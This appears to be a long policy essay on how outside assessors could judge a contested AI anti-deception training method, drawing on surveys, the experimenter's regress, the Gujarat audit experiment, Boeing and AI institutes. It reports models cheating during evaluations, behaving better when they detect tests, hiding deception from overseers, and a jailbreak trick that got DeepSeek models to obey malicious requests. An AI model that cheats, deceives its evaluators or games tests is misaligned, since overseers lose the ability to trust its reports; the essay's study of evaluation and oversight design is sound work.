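Participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%. The concerned group's top cruxes tended to involve alignment research, whereas the sceptics' involved lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A verdict on A's method might therefore matter a great deal to one group and hardly at all to the other.

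*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025) is a small study whose organisers chose participants because they disagreed. Only two of the sceptics were specialists, so the study mostly compares specialists with forecasters and is weaker evidence of how two alignment researchers would argue.

A survey of 111 AI experts covers more people who work on the technology. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors of machine learning papers, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of those who replied were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the averages for four of them were:

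| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups were fairly close on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but much further apart on whether people could still switch it off. Field describes two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

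Many respondents also knew little about safety research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The share was 58% for "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI on work they cannot easily check, and 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't fit the table in the same paper.) The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with some standard machine learning concepts.

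Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and suggests starting by explaining the basics better. That may help, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so concern could lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. The forecasting study also suggests that education alone may not resolve the disagreement, since sceptics who spent 80 hours on it barely changed their views. Field's safety group had only about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

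These numbers make it hard to choose a panel for A and B. Most machine learning experts picked at random would know little about scalable oversight, the field closest to A's method. A panel of safety researchers would know the subject, but B could object that nearly all of them share an outlook. A broad body like the UN panel avoids that objection by drawing its members from academia, business, civil society, government and international organisations, but it has fewer places for specialists.

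### How prior beliefs affect a verdict on A's method

None of these forecasts is about A's method, but someone who thinks alignment is very hard will expect most new methods to fail. Imagine a pessimist on the panel who gives the method a 10% chance of working before seeing any results, and an optimist who gives it 70%. The method then passes a test that 90% of working methods would pass. How far the two members should move depends on how often the test approves useless methods (its false pass rate). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these figures:

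| False pass rate | Pessimist, starting at 10% | Optimist, starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 78% |
| 5% | 67% | 98% |
| 5%, and the method passes two independent tests | 97% | 99.9% |

The poor test leaves the two members slightly further apart than they began, while the good one brings them close to agreement after the second pass. The answer members reach can therefore depend on their prior beliefs when the evidence is weak and stop doing so when it improves.

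The calculation assumes that both members accept the false pass rate, but with deception they probably wouldn't. The pessimist may believe that most useless methods would pass because they teach a model to hide its behaviour, and the optimist may believe that very few would. They would then draw different conclusions from the same clean result, and more results from the same test would not help them agree.

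### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins called this trap the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). His main example was the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Their results refuted Weber only if their detectors worked. But a working detector was one that gave the right answer, and the physicists disagreed about whether there were any waves to detect.

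B can use the same reasoning against any test that A's models pass. A good test for deception finds deception when it is there. If the test finds none, A will conclude that the method works and B will conclude that the test missed the deception. If the test did find deception, A could reply that it had mistaken honest errors for lies.

Even a measurement of ability can depend on a judgement of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated during METR's evaluation, and METR (2026) found that its measurement of the model's performance on software tasks "depends heavily" on how it detected and treated some of the model's behaviour. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 60 of 100 runs, fails in 20 and cheats to get an answer in the other 20. Its success rate is 60% if the assessor counts cheating as failure, 75% if it discards those runs, and 80% if it accepts them. The assessor would still have to choose how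 to count cheating even if it did more runs.

The assessor could avoid the regress by planting known faults. If it hid 20 deliberately deceptive models among ordinary ones, the number caught would show how well the test detects deception, without relying on A's disputed models. Physicists did something similar with later gravitational-wave detectors in 2010, when a small team secretly added a fake signal to the data and their colleagues analysed it for months before learning that it was not real.

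Collins was not convinced that calibration settles such disputes. Weber's critics had tested their equipment with artificial pulses, and Weber answered that real waves might have a different form. B could similarly reply that real deception may not look like the planted kind. B's reply would be stronger than Weber's, because Einstein's theory predicts the shape of the signal, while no theory predicts what deception that arises by accident in training should look like. Even if the assessor caught all 20 planted models, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%, and that limit would apply only to deception similar to what the assessor had planted.

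A sensible response would be to let B plant the faults. B's engineers could build the models they thought most likely to fool the test, within an agreed budget. If the test caught these models, B would have to argue that ordinary training hides deception better than B's own experts can on purpose. That is possible, but much harder to defend than the claim that the test might have missed something.

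The assessor can also run the test where there should be nothing to find. The philosopher of science Allan Franklin, who disputed Collins's account, argued that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results. For example, Weber reported matching signals in two sets of recordings that turned out to be hours apart because of a mistake about time zones. Physicists could count this against his results without knowing whether gravitational waves existed. Similarly, the assessor could compare two copies of B's model without applying A's method to either. If the test showed a large difference between them, both companies should distrust the test.

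A and B could also agree in advance what counts as success. They might sign a statement that the method works if the test catches at least 18 of the 20 planted models, the treated copy in every pair misreports less than half as often as the untreated one, and the treated copies don't suspect they're being tested more often than the untreated ones do. B would have to list its objections to the test before seeing the results, so it couldn't invent one afterwards. Surprises would still happen, and B might refuse to sign, but customers and regulators would at least learn something about B's doubts from a refusal.

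The forecasting study similarly searched for cruxes, and its best question was expected to close only a twentieth of the gap. But its participants were arguing about the fate of humanity by 2100. An experiment could produce evidence in weeks on the question dividing A and B, which is how a training method affects false reports.

### A dispute that five experts could settle

In November 2026, a committee of five outside experts accepted an OpenAI model's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined. The theory belongs to the branch of physics that describes the forces between subatomic particles. The model wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

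The arrangement was partly an experiment in how to check AI results. In October, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described OpenAI's AI-written manuscripts as a form of raw research data and said OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the manuscripts.

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the intended claim. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The blog also covers 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main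 theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

The committee therefore concentrated on what the proof's definitions and theorem meant. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that its theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also criticised the lack of proper credit for the earlier work the proof builds on.

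A has a similar gap between its test figures and its claim about deception. The physicists could close theirs because specialists largely agreed on what a Yang–Mills theory has to satisfy. One of the five, Arthur Jaffe, had worked with Edward Witten on the official description of the problem long before any AI system could attempt it. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* sets out the physics and the mathematical question. Nobody has written a comparable description of an honest AI model that both A and B would accept.

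The evidence also differed, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, while a proof stays the same when someone examines it. Anyone with the files can recheck a proof, although some proofs require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician's own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but who owned the machine made no difference to whether the code would compile.

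No competitor had to delay a product because the committee accepted the proof, but the committee still ran into trouble over fairness. It kept OpenAI's material private while checking it, which Douglas and colleagues say caused "a good deal of controversy". They still think a short, fixed delay is useful, but decided that the physics community should set the policy in an open discussion. Until then, they will release material as it arrives, and they have marked the remaining OpenAI files as unassessed. An arbiter between A and B should expect at least as much suspicion and should publish its rules on secrecy before it receives any evidence.

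### Can outsiders judge a method they did not build?

OpenAI, itself a developer, holds that outsiders can at least contribute to such judgements. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them, and to guard against blind spots. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) went further, announcing that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme is too new to show how well they can do this. OpenAI's decision to let them work inside the company suggests that it thinks outsiders can judge its work, though it may have done so for publicity.

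Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, took the opposite view on American television in May 2023. He argued that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible, and that companies should work out the limits before governments wrote rules based on them. Schmidt was speaking about AI regulation in general, six months before Britain opened its institute, and outsiders have learned a lot since then. His argument still holds fairly well for the details of training. A's engineers know which settings they tried and abandoned, and no assessor could reconstruct all of that from the records.

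Developers have a weaker claim to judge when they don't understand their own results, as when researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret Anthropic's private evidence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that all oversight assumes an overseer who can evaluate the system, and that this assumption fails as AI becomes more capable than the people checking it. Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use in sentencing. COMPAS is a trade secret, but any competent reviewer could understand it if it were disclosed. Rost thinks that even full access to the weights and training logs would not be enough for frontier models that recognise tests. Rost's ratings of six oversight arrangements are one person's judgement, offered as hypotheses. If the argument is right, it applies to A's engineers as well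 as to outsiders, because knowing more about how they trained the model gives them no special way to see whether it is deceiving them.

Collins comes closest to the view that no panel can settle a question that depends on prior beliefs. He thought that experiments alone could not end disputes like the one over Weber's gravitational waves, and that scientists closed it partly through reputation, persuasion and their sense of what was plausible. Rosenberg and colleagues are more cautious. They observe that thoughtful people debated at length and converged very little, and they leave open how much of the remaining disagreement came from reasoning and how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words.

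Collins's view fits the broadest version of A's claim, that the method stops models from deceiving their overseers in all circumstances. Nobody could test that fully, so a panel's answer would mostly reflect what its members already believed. Competent outsiders with matched copies and enough access could judge the narrower claim, that the method reduces false reports in a test that catches planted deception. B could reasonably act on that verdict while still doubting the broader claim.

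The panel should therefore include people who expect the method to fail, some of them nominated by B. Before the tests, each member should write down how likely they think the method is to work, how often a useless method would pass, and what result would change their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both of their groups, one of the questions whose answer would most change people's forecasts was whether their own peers would change their views over time. B's engineers may react the same way, and a result that persuaded the sceptics B had chosen would probably impress them more than a unanimous verdict from people who had expected the method to work.

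## Independence from companies and governments

The sceptics B nominates still need someone to pay them, and they need A's engineers to explain A's files. If A provides both, B may stop trusting even its own nominees. Even an assessor with deep access and excellent staff can be subject to capture, meaning that its judgement comes to favour the interests of the companies it examines or the government it answers to.

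### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in a 1971 article, where he argued that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although almost everyone who writes about capture cites him.

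Stigler started from the state's power to compel. A government can grant subsidies, keep new competitors out of a market, restrict substitute products and fix prices, all of which can be very valuable to an established company. The company will therefore spend heavily to influence the rules, while each voter loses only a little and rarely notices.

Stigler had limited evidence for his theory. He studied limits on truck weights and licences for occupations such as dentistry, and described his own licensing results as "not robust". The same patterns could have arisen if states regulated where the public most needed it. Carrigan and Coglianese think Stigler's phrase "as a rule" overstates the power of business, which often fights costly regulation and loses. But they credit him with making economists ask who gains from a regulation.

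A would gain a great deal from a rule that required its method, because B and every newcomer would have to pay to adopt it. A therefore has a reason to influence the choice of test long before anyone runs it.

Stigler wrote mainly about industry, but an assessor can also bend towards the politicians who control its budget. Five routes seem most relevant to AI:

| Route | How it could bend a verdict | A sign outsiders could look for |
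|---|---|---|
| Money | The assessor wants A to hire it again | A supplies much of its income, or its results cluster just on the passing side |
| Future jobs | Its staff hope to work for A | Staff who later joined A had been gentler on A than colleagues who stayed |
| Dependence for information | Only A can explain the evidence, and A can stop explaining | The assessor examines only what A's documents mention |
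| Shared outlook | Its staff trained with A's and trust the same methods | Its mistakes mostly favour A, even when it has nothing to gain |
| Political direction | Officials want a particular answer, or none | Reports stop, arrive late or change after officials read them |

These signs justify a closer look, but most have innocent explanations. People who leave an institute for a developer may just want a higher salary. A shared outlook is the hardest to detect because the assessor believes its verdict and would pass any check of its finances.

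The usual limits on financial ties would also be hard to apply. According to Brundage and colleagues, other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are few frontier developers, and an assessor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each. Many AI experts own shares in the companies, and former employees can't always sell theirs at short notice because several of the companies are private.

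Stigler thought it was pointless to preach to regulators about serving the public. He wanted their rewards to be unrelated to what they did for the industry. Four decades later, economists tried a very similar approach with pollution auditors in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to have an annual environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same factory and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

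The audits were often priced too low to be genuine. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors presumably made up at least part of their data.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

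- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Duflo and colleagues call these "backchecks".
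- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the study, the researchers also ran backchecks at some of the plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the backchecks found that only 56% were, so around 29% of readings were falsely reported as legal.

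Auditors who invented a reading tended to put it just below the limit, where it would pass without looking suspiciously good. The table gives the share of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new system | 39% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the client hadn't chosen them. This is probably the most important result for other fields, because the same firms behaved differently when their incentives changed, which rules out the explanation that the new system merely attracted better auditors.

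Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was small.

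The experiment couldn't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Reported pollution jumped at those plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues also warn that two years may be too short to see the system decay, for instance if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

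### What carries over to AI

AI developers today usually decide which outside assessors to invite, much as factories chose their auditors under the old Gujarat system, and negotiate the terms in private. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessors are generally funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers, so they depend less on the companies they assess for money than Gujarat's auditors did. But even an unpaid assessor needs the developer's permission to examine its next model, and the developer could withhold that permission as easily as a factory could switch auditors.

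Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, so no auditor depended on any one plant, and a plant had little idea which auditor it would get. But perhaps only three or four organisations could assess A's method, so even if the draw were random, A could prepare for each of them, and each would expect to meet A again. Rotating assessors every year would also waste much of what they had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where the auditor needs time to understand the client.

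A bigger difference is that nobody can easily measure deception a second time. A college with the right instruments could return to a factory and measure the pollution from its boiler. A second team testing A's model for deception would probably use a similar test, which the model might also recognise. Paying assessors to agree with each other could then make matters worse, since two teams using the same faulty test would agree and both collect the bonus.

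Planted faults could partly replace the backchecks. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract, proposed by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the worker reports it. An overseer could similarly mix a few deliberately deceptive models, and a few known to be clean, with the copies from A and B, and pay the assessor according to how many of the planted models it classified correctly. This would reward careful work, at least on deception that resembles the planted kind, and discourage an assessor from passing or failing everything.

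Simpler questions, such as whether A had run one set of tests or twenty, would be easier to recheck. Random backchecks would probably work about as well for these as they did in Gujarat.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether auditors come to share the outlook of the people they audit. Its auditors spent about a day at a plant on each visit, and their main failing was apparently inventing numbers for money. An assessor who works beside A's researchers for eleven weeks may come to like them and see problems as they do, and a flat fee wouldn't prevent that. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman, who thinks auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

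### Boeing and the delegated checks

An assessor can also become dependent without being paid a fee. In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Both crashes involved MCAS, new flight control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

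Under a long-standing scheme, Boeing employees did some of the FAA's checking on its behalf, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes. There is a good practical argument for this, since the people who designed an aircraft know it best and a regulator would need an enormous staff to match them. But these employees were checking their own company's product while the company was under intense pressure to deliver it.

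The House Transportation Committee investigated the case for 18 months. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The majority party's staff wrote the report, so a reader might suspect political bias. One of its main findings was that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety. According to Good Morning America, the committee thought this had helped Boeing avoid closer scrutiny by the FAA and extra training for pilots.

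The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, as AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports. This conclusion is less dramatic but may be more worrying, because the failure required no bribery or breach of procedure. The FAA looked hardest at what Boeing had labelled as important, and Boeing had mislabelled MCAS.

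Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve. The agency later settled two cases against Boeing for $1.21 million in total, a trivial sum for a company of Boeing's size. Both cases included allegations of undue pressure on, or interference with, the employees who acted for the FAA, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. A 2020 law allows larger penalties for such pressure.

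Something similar could happen in a trial of A's method. The companies' engineers would train the matched copies, so they would be the first to notice anything odd. If A's engineers decided that a strange result was a harmless bug and left it out of their notes, the assessor might never ask about it. The contract should let the assessor decide which events matter, and should protect employees who report problems directly to the assessor.

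### Who directs the American testing institute?

Government funding could free an assessor from relying on company money, but governments have interests of their own. The recent history of CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, shows how quickly its position can change.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of CAISSI's parent institute has also been CAISSI's acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

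In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Two former officials later told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

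A White House official told The Information that the change was made because there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department and CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made. An independent institute can still achieve nothing if nobody in power listens to it. Some outsiders told the Associated Press that the move could give a tiny office more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

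Critics fear that officials could change or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but outsiders would normally look for it in CAISSI's published reports, and CAISSI has stopped publishing them. If CAISSI now told the White House that A's method was useless, B might never find out.

An institute with $10 million a year can't train its own matched models or hire many people who know how, so it has to rely on developers for much of its information. Frequent changes of leadership could also make it less independent, because a director who expects to be gone within months is in a weak position to resist a company or a minister.

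CAISSI's relationship with the White House would matter even if A and B were both American. If A were on good terms with the administration and B had publicly quarrelled with it, B would see a verdict in A's favour as a political reward. A verdict against A would be more convincing, because the officials in charge presumably wanted the opposite.

### A secret test with one judge

The government's newer testing scheme raises the question of who sets the standard. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It tells several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies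 after consulting other officials.

Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order explicitly creates no compulsory licence or approval.

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

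The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. With no outside check, nobody with the right expertise is positioned to catch a mistake. The paper slightly overstates the director's formal power, since the order involves several departments in designing the process. But they all belong to the same administration, so the objection largely stands.

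The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already work with classified material, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need developers' money. They would still depend on the Defense Department, which already pays them and would choose which of them to use. Even so, the proposal would be an improvement, since a second group of specialists could find errors in the benchmark without having the power to overrule the NSA.

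Respectable reasons support the government's design. The order does not explain why the process is classified, but published tests of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. The order also states that the administration refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls a voluntary framework a workable starting point. According to BGR, President Trump had rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had concerns. The final order was scaled back.

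*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral Congressional Research Service briefing for American legislators, lists the weaknesses of a voluntary scheme: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The briefing also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. After that, developers may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary review.

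The scheme could not settle A's claim, because it measures hacking ability, not honesty. If officials used the same design to test alignment, B would learn that one agency had judged A's model to have passed a secret test with a secret threshold, but would have no way to tell whether that verdict was sound or merely convenient.

### When a government judges a foreign rival

B might also be a foreign company. On 30 September 2025, CAISSI, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's were behind in performance, cost and security. In one test, when testers used a common trick to get around the models' safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

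The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results of the evaluation of DeepSeek's models proved that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. These claims went well beyond what benchmark scores can show. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, replied that the evaluation was a political attack presented as science and that it had found no spyware or back doors in the models.

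Both could be partly right. A gap between 94% and 8% is far too large to be an accident of testing, and researchers at the American company Cisco had already reported in January 2025 that an earlier DeepSeek model failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. Politics probably had more influence on the choice of questions, which can slant an evaluation even when every number in it is accurate. CAISI measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives because the administration had asked for such tests in its AI plan, but it did not run a matching test for American narratives.

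Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a sceptic in Beijing or Berlin can repeat much of their evaluation. Closed models lack this protection. If an American institute failed a closed model from a foreign company, or passed one from an American company, outsiders would have to take the institute's word.

Executive Order 14409 makes it policy to cultivate America's AI capabilities and refers to the country's "global AI dominance". A Chinese developer would find it hard to accept an arbiter operating under that policy, and an American developer would presumably feel the same about a Chinese institute. An institute's verdict would be more credible abroad if it went against a developer from its own country. A joint verdict from two governments would also be more credible, though close allies such as Britain and the United States, whose institutes tested China's Kimi K3 together in 2026, might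 share a bias.

### The UK institute and its partners

UK AISI looks stronger on several of these points. The government funds it, and Brundage and colleagues put that funding at £66 million a year. They also say it stands out among government bodies for how much it publishes about its methods and findings, though this is still limited.

The institute has close ties to AI developers. Several of its leaders came from these companies, and it used Anthropic's testing tool in its study of sabotage. Anthropic is also one of the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that the institute launched in July 2025. The grants don't pay for the institute's tests of Anthropic's models, but a sceptical competitor would probably want to know about them.

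The British government has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the same companies. In 2025, it signed a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and another with OpenAI that also covered possible investment in British data centres. A minister hoping for a new data centre might not welcome a damaging report on the company that would build it. Nobody has shown that such hopes have influenced the institute, and its staff may never have heard about them.

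UK AISI's record suggests that its partnerships with the two companies haven't had much effect on its independence. In July 2026, it published cheating rates for named models from both companies. None of the five models did well, and the developers don't seem to have punished the institute. It nearly lost early access that September because the White House had asked for the restriction. An institute captured by its partners would be unlikely to publish such rates, though UK AISI might still avoid subjects that would hurt its partners more, and outsiders can't count the studies it decided not to do.

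A could cite this record as a reason to trust UK AISI. B would ask whether the institute had ever told a partner that the partner's most valuable safety claim was wrong, which is a harder test of independence than reporting that everyone's models cheat.

### Proposed safeguards

Most proposals try to stop an assessor's future income from depending on its verdict. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an assessor may still hope for repeat business. They list other possible funding sources, including insurers, customers, regulators and an industry-wide levy. They don't choose among these, but they want to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

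Pooled fees would be affordable. If six developers each paid $2 million a year, the fund could pay for up to twelve audits a year at the $1 million minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their second level of assurance. But if contributions depended on revenue, one or two large developers might supply most of the money, and a threat to leave would put as much pressure on the fund as a client puts on an auditor. The companies should therefore pay several years in advance, or a law should compel them to pay. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem because the researchers had raised the money for its central fund themselves.

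When two companies dispute a claim, a cheaper option is for them to hire an assessor together, on equal terms. The Gujarat auditors had one paying client, who always wanted low readings. Here, A wants its method to pass and B wants it to fail, so the assessor would have less reason to favour either. This would no longer work if one of them was likely to bring the assessor much more work in future. It also wouldn't protect the public when both companies disliked a finding, such as evidence that neither company's models could be trusted.

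A and B could choose the assessor by each striking names from an agreed list and then drawing lots among the rest. This would preserve some of the benefit of random assignment even with few candidates. A and B should also give the assessor the right to publish its verdict on a fixed date without either company's approval. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies get a chance to correct factual errors, that the final record include their objections, and that arbitration settle disputes over redactions.

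Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between a developer and an assessor, address the risk that the hope of future jobs could influence assessors. They are standard in finance, but AI has a much smaller pool of people to draw on. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. A two-year wait would exclude many of the people who know how a recent model was trained. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit.

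The most ambitious safeguard is a body that oversees the auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to set standards for auditors and inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, which would be the closest equivalent to the Gujarat backchecks.

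Such a body could itself be captured. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend several sources of funding, many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and a role for more than one government in appointing and removing the board. In 2026 the administration fired one CAISSI director, the next resigned, and the administration reportedly planned to move three senior officials to the White House. An overseer that answered only to that administration would be no safer than CAISSI, so involving more than one government is especially important.

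### The case for close ties

All of these safeguards put some distance between the assessor and the company, which makes it harder for the assessor to get the company's help. A Gujarat auditor could do the job in a day with a measuring instrument, but an assessor of A's method needs weeks of explanation from A's engineers, who are likely to be franker with people they know and trust. METR has said that its work depends on strong working relationships with developers, and those relationships gave it access to their offices. If A were forced to accept a stranger, that assessor might receive every document the contract required but very little help in understanding them.

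Close ties also build skill, because people who work alongside a developer learn how current models are trained. A strict ban on contact would leave assessors' knowledge a year or two out of date, which could make them more dependent on what developers told them. Boeing's regulator needed the company's help partly because it understood the aircraft poorly.

This objection is strong against complete separation but weaker against safeguards that reduce access only slightly. Publication rights, disclosure of financial ties and advance payment don't stop anyone from talking to A's engineers. Random assignment and long cooling-off periods reduce access more, because they break up relationships that took years to build.

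A and B could also divide the work between two teams. The first would spend weeks inside both companies, gathering evidence and recording its findings. The second, with no past or expected future relationship with either company, would question the first and decide whether the method had passed the test that A and B agreed on. The second team would understand the models less well and would sometimes miss a subtle point. But it wouldn't have to worry about losing access to either company, and B would have little reason to accuse it of favoring A.

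## Cases where rivals accepted or rejected a scientific verdict

No AI developer has yet gone through the kind of trial that A and B would need. But governments and companies with far more at stake have taken scientific disputes to outside experts since the 1950s. Some accepted findings that meant losing money or giving up secrecy, while others rejected the findings or cited a second body with a more convenient answer.

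### Geneva, 1958: how to detect a hidden nuclear test

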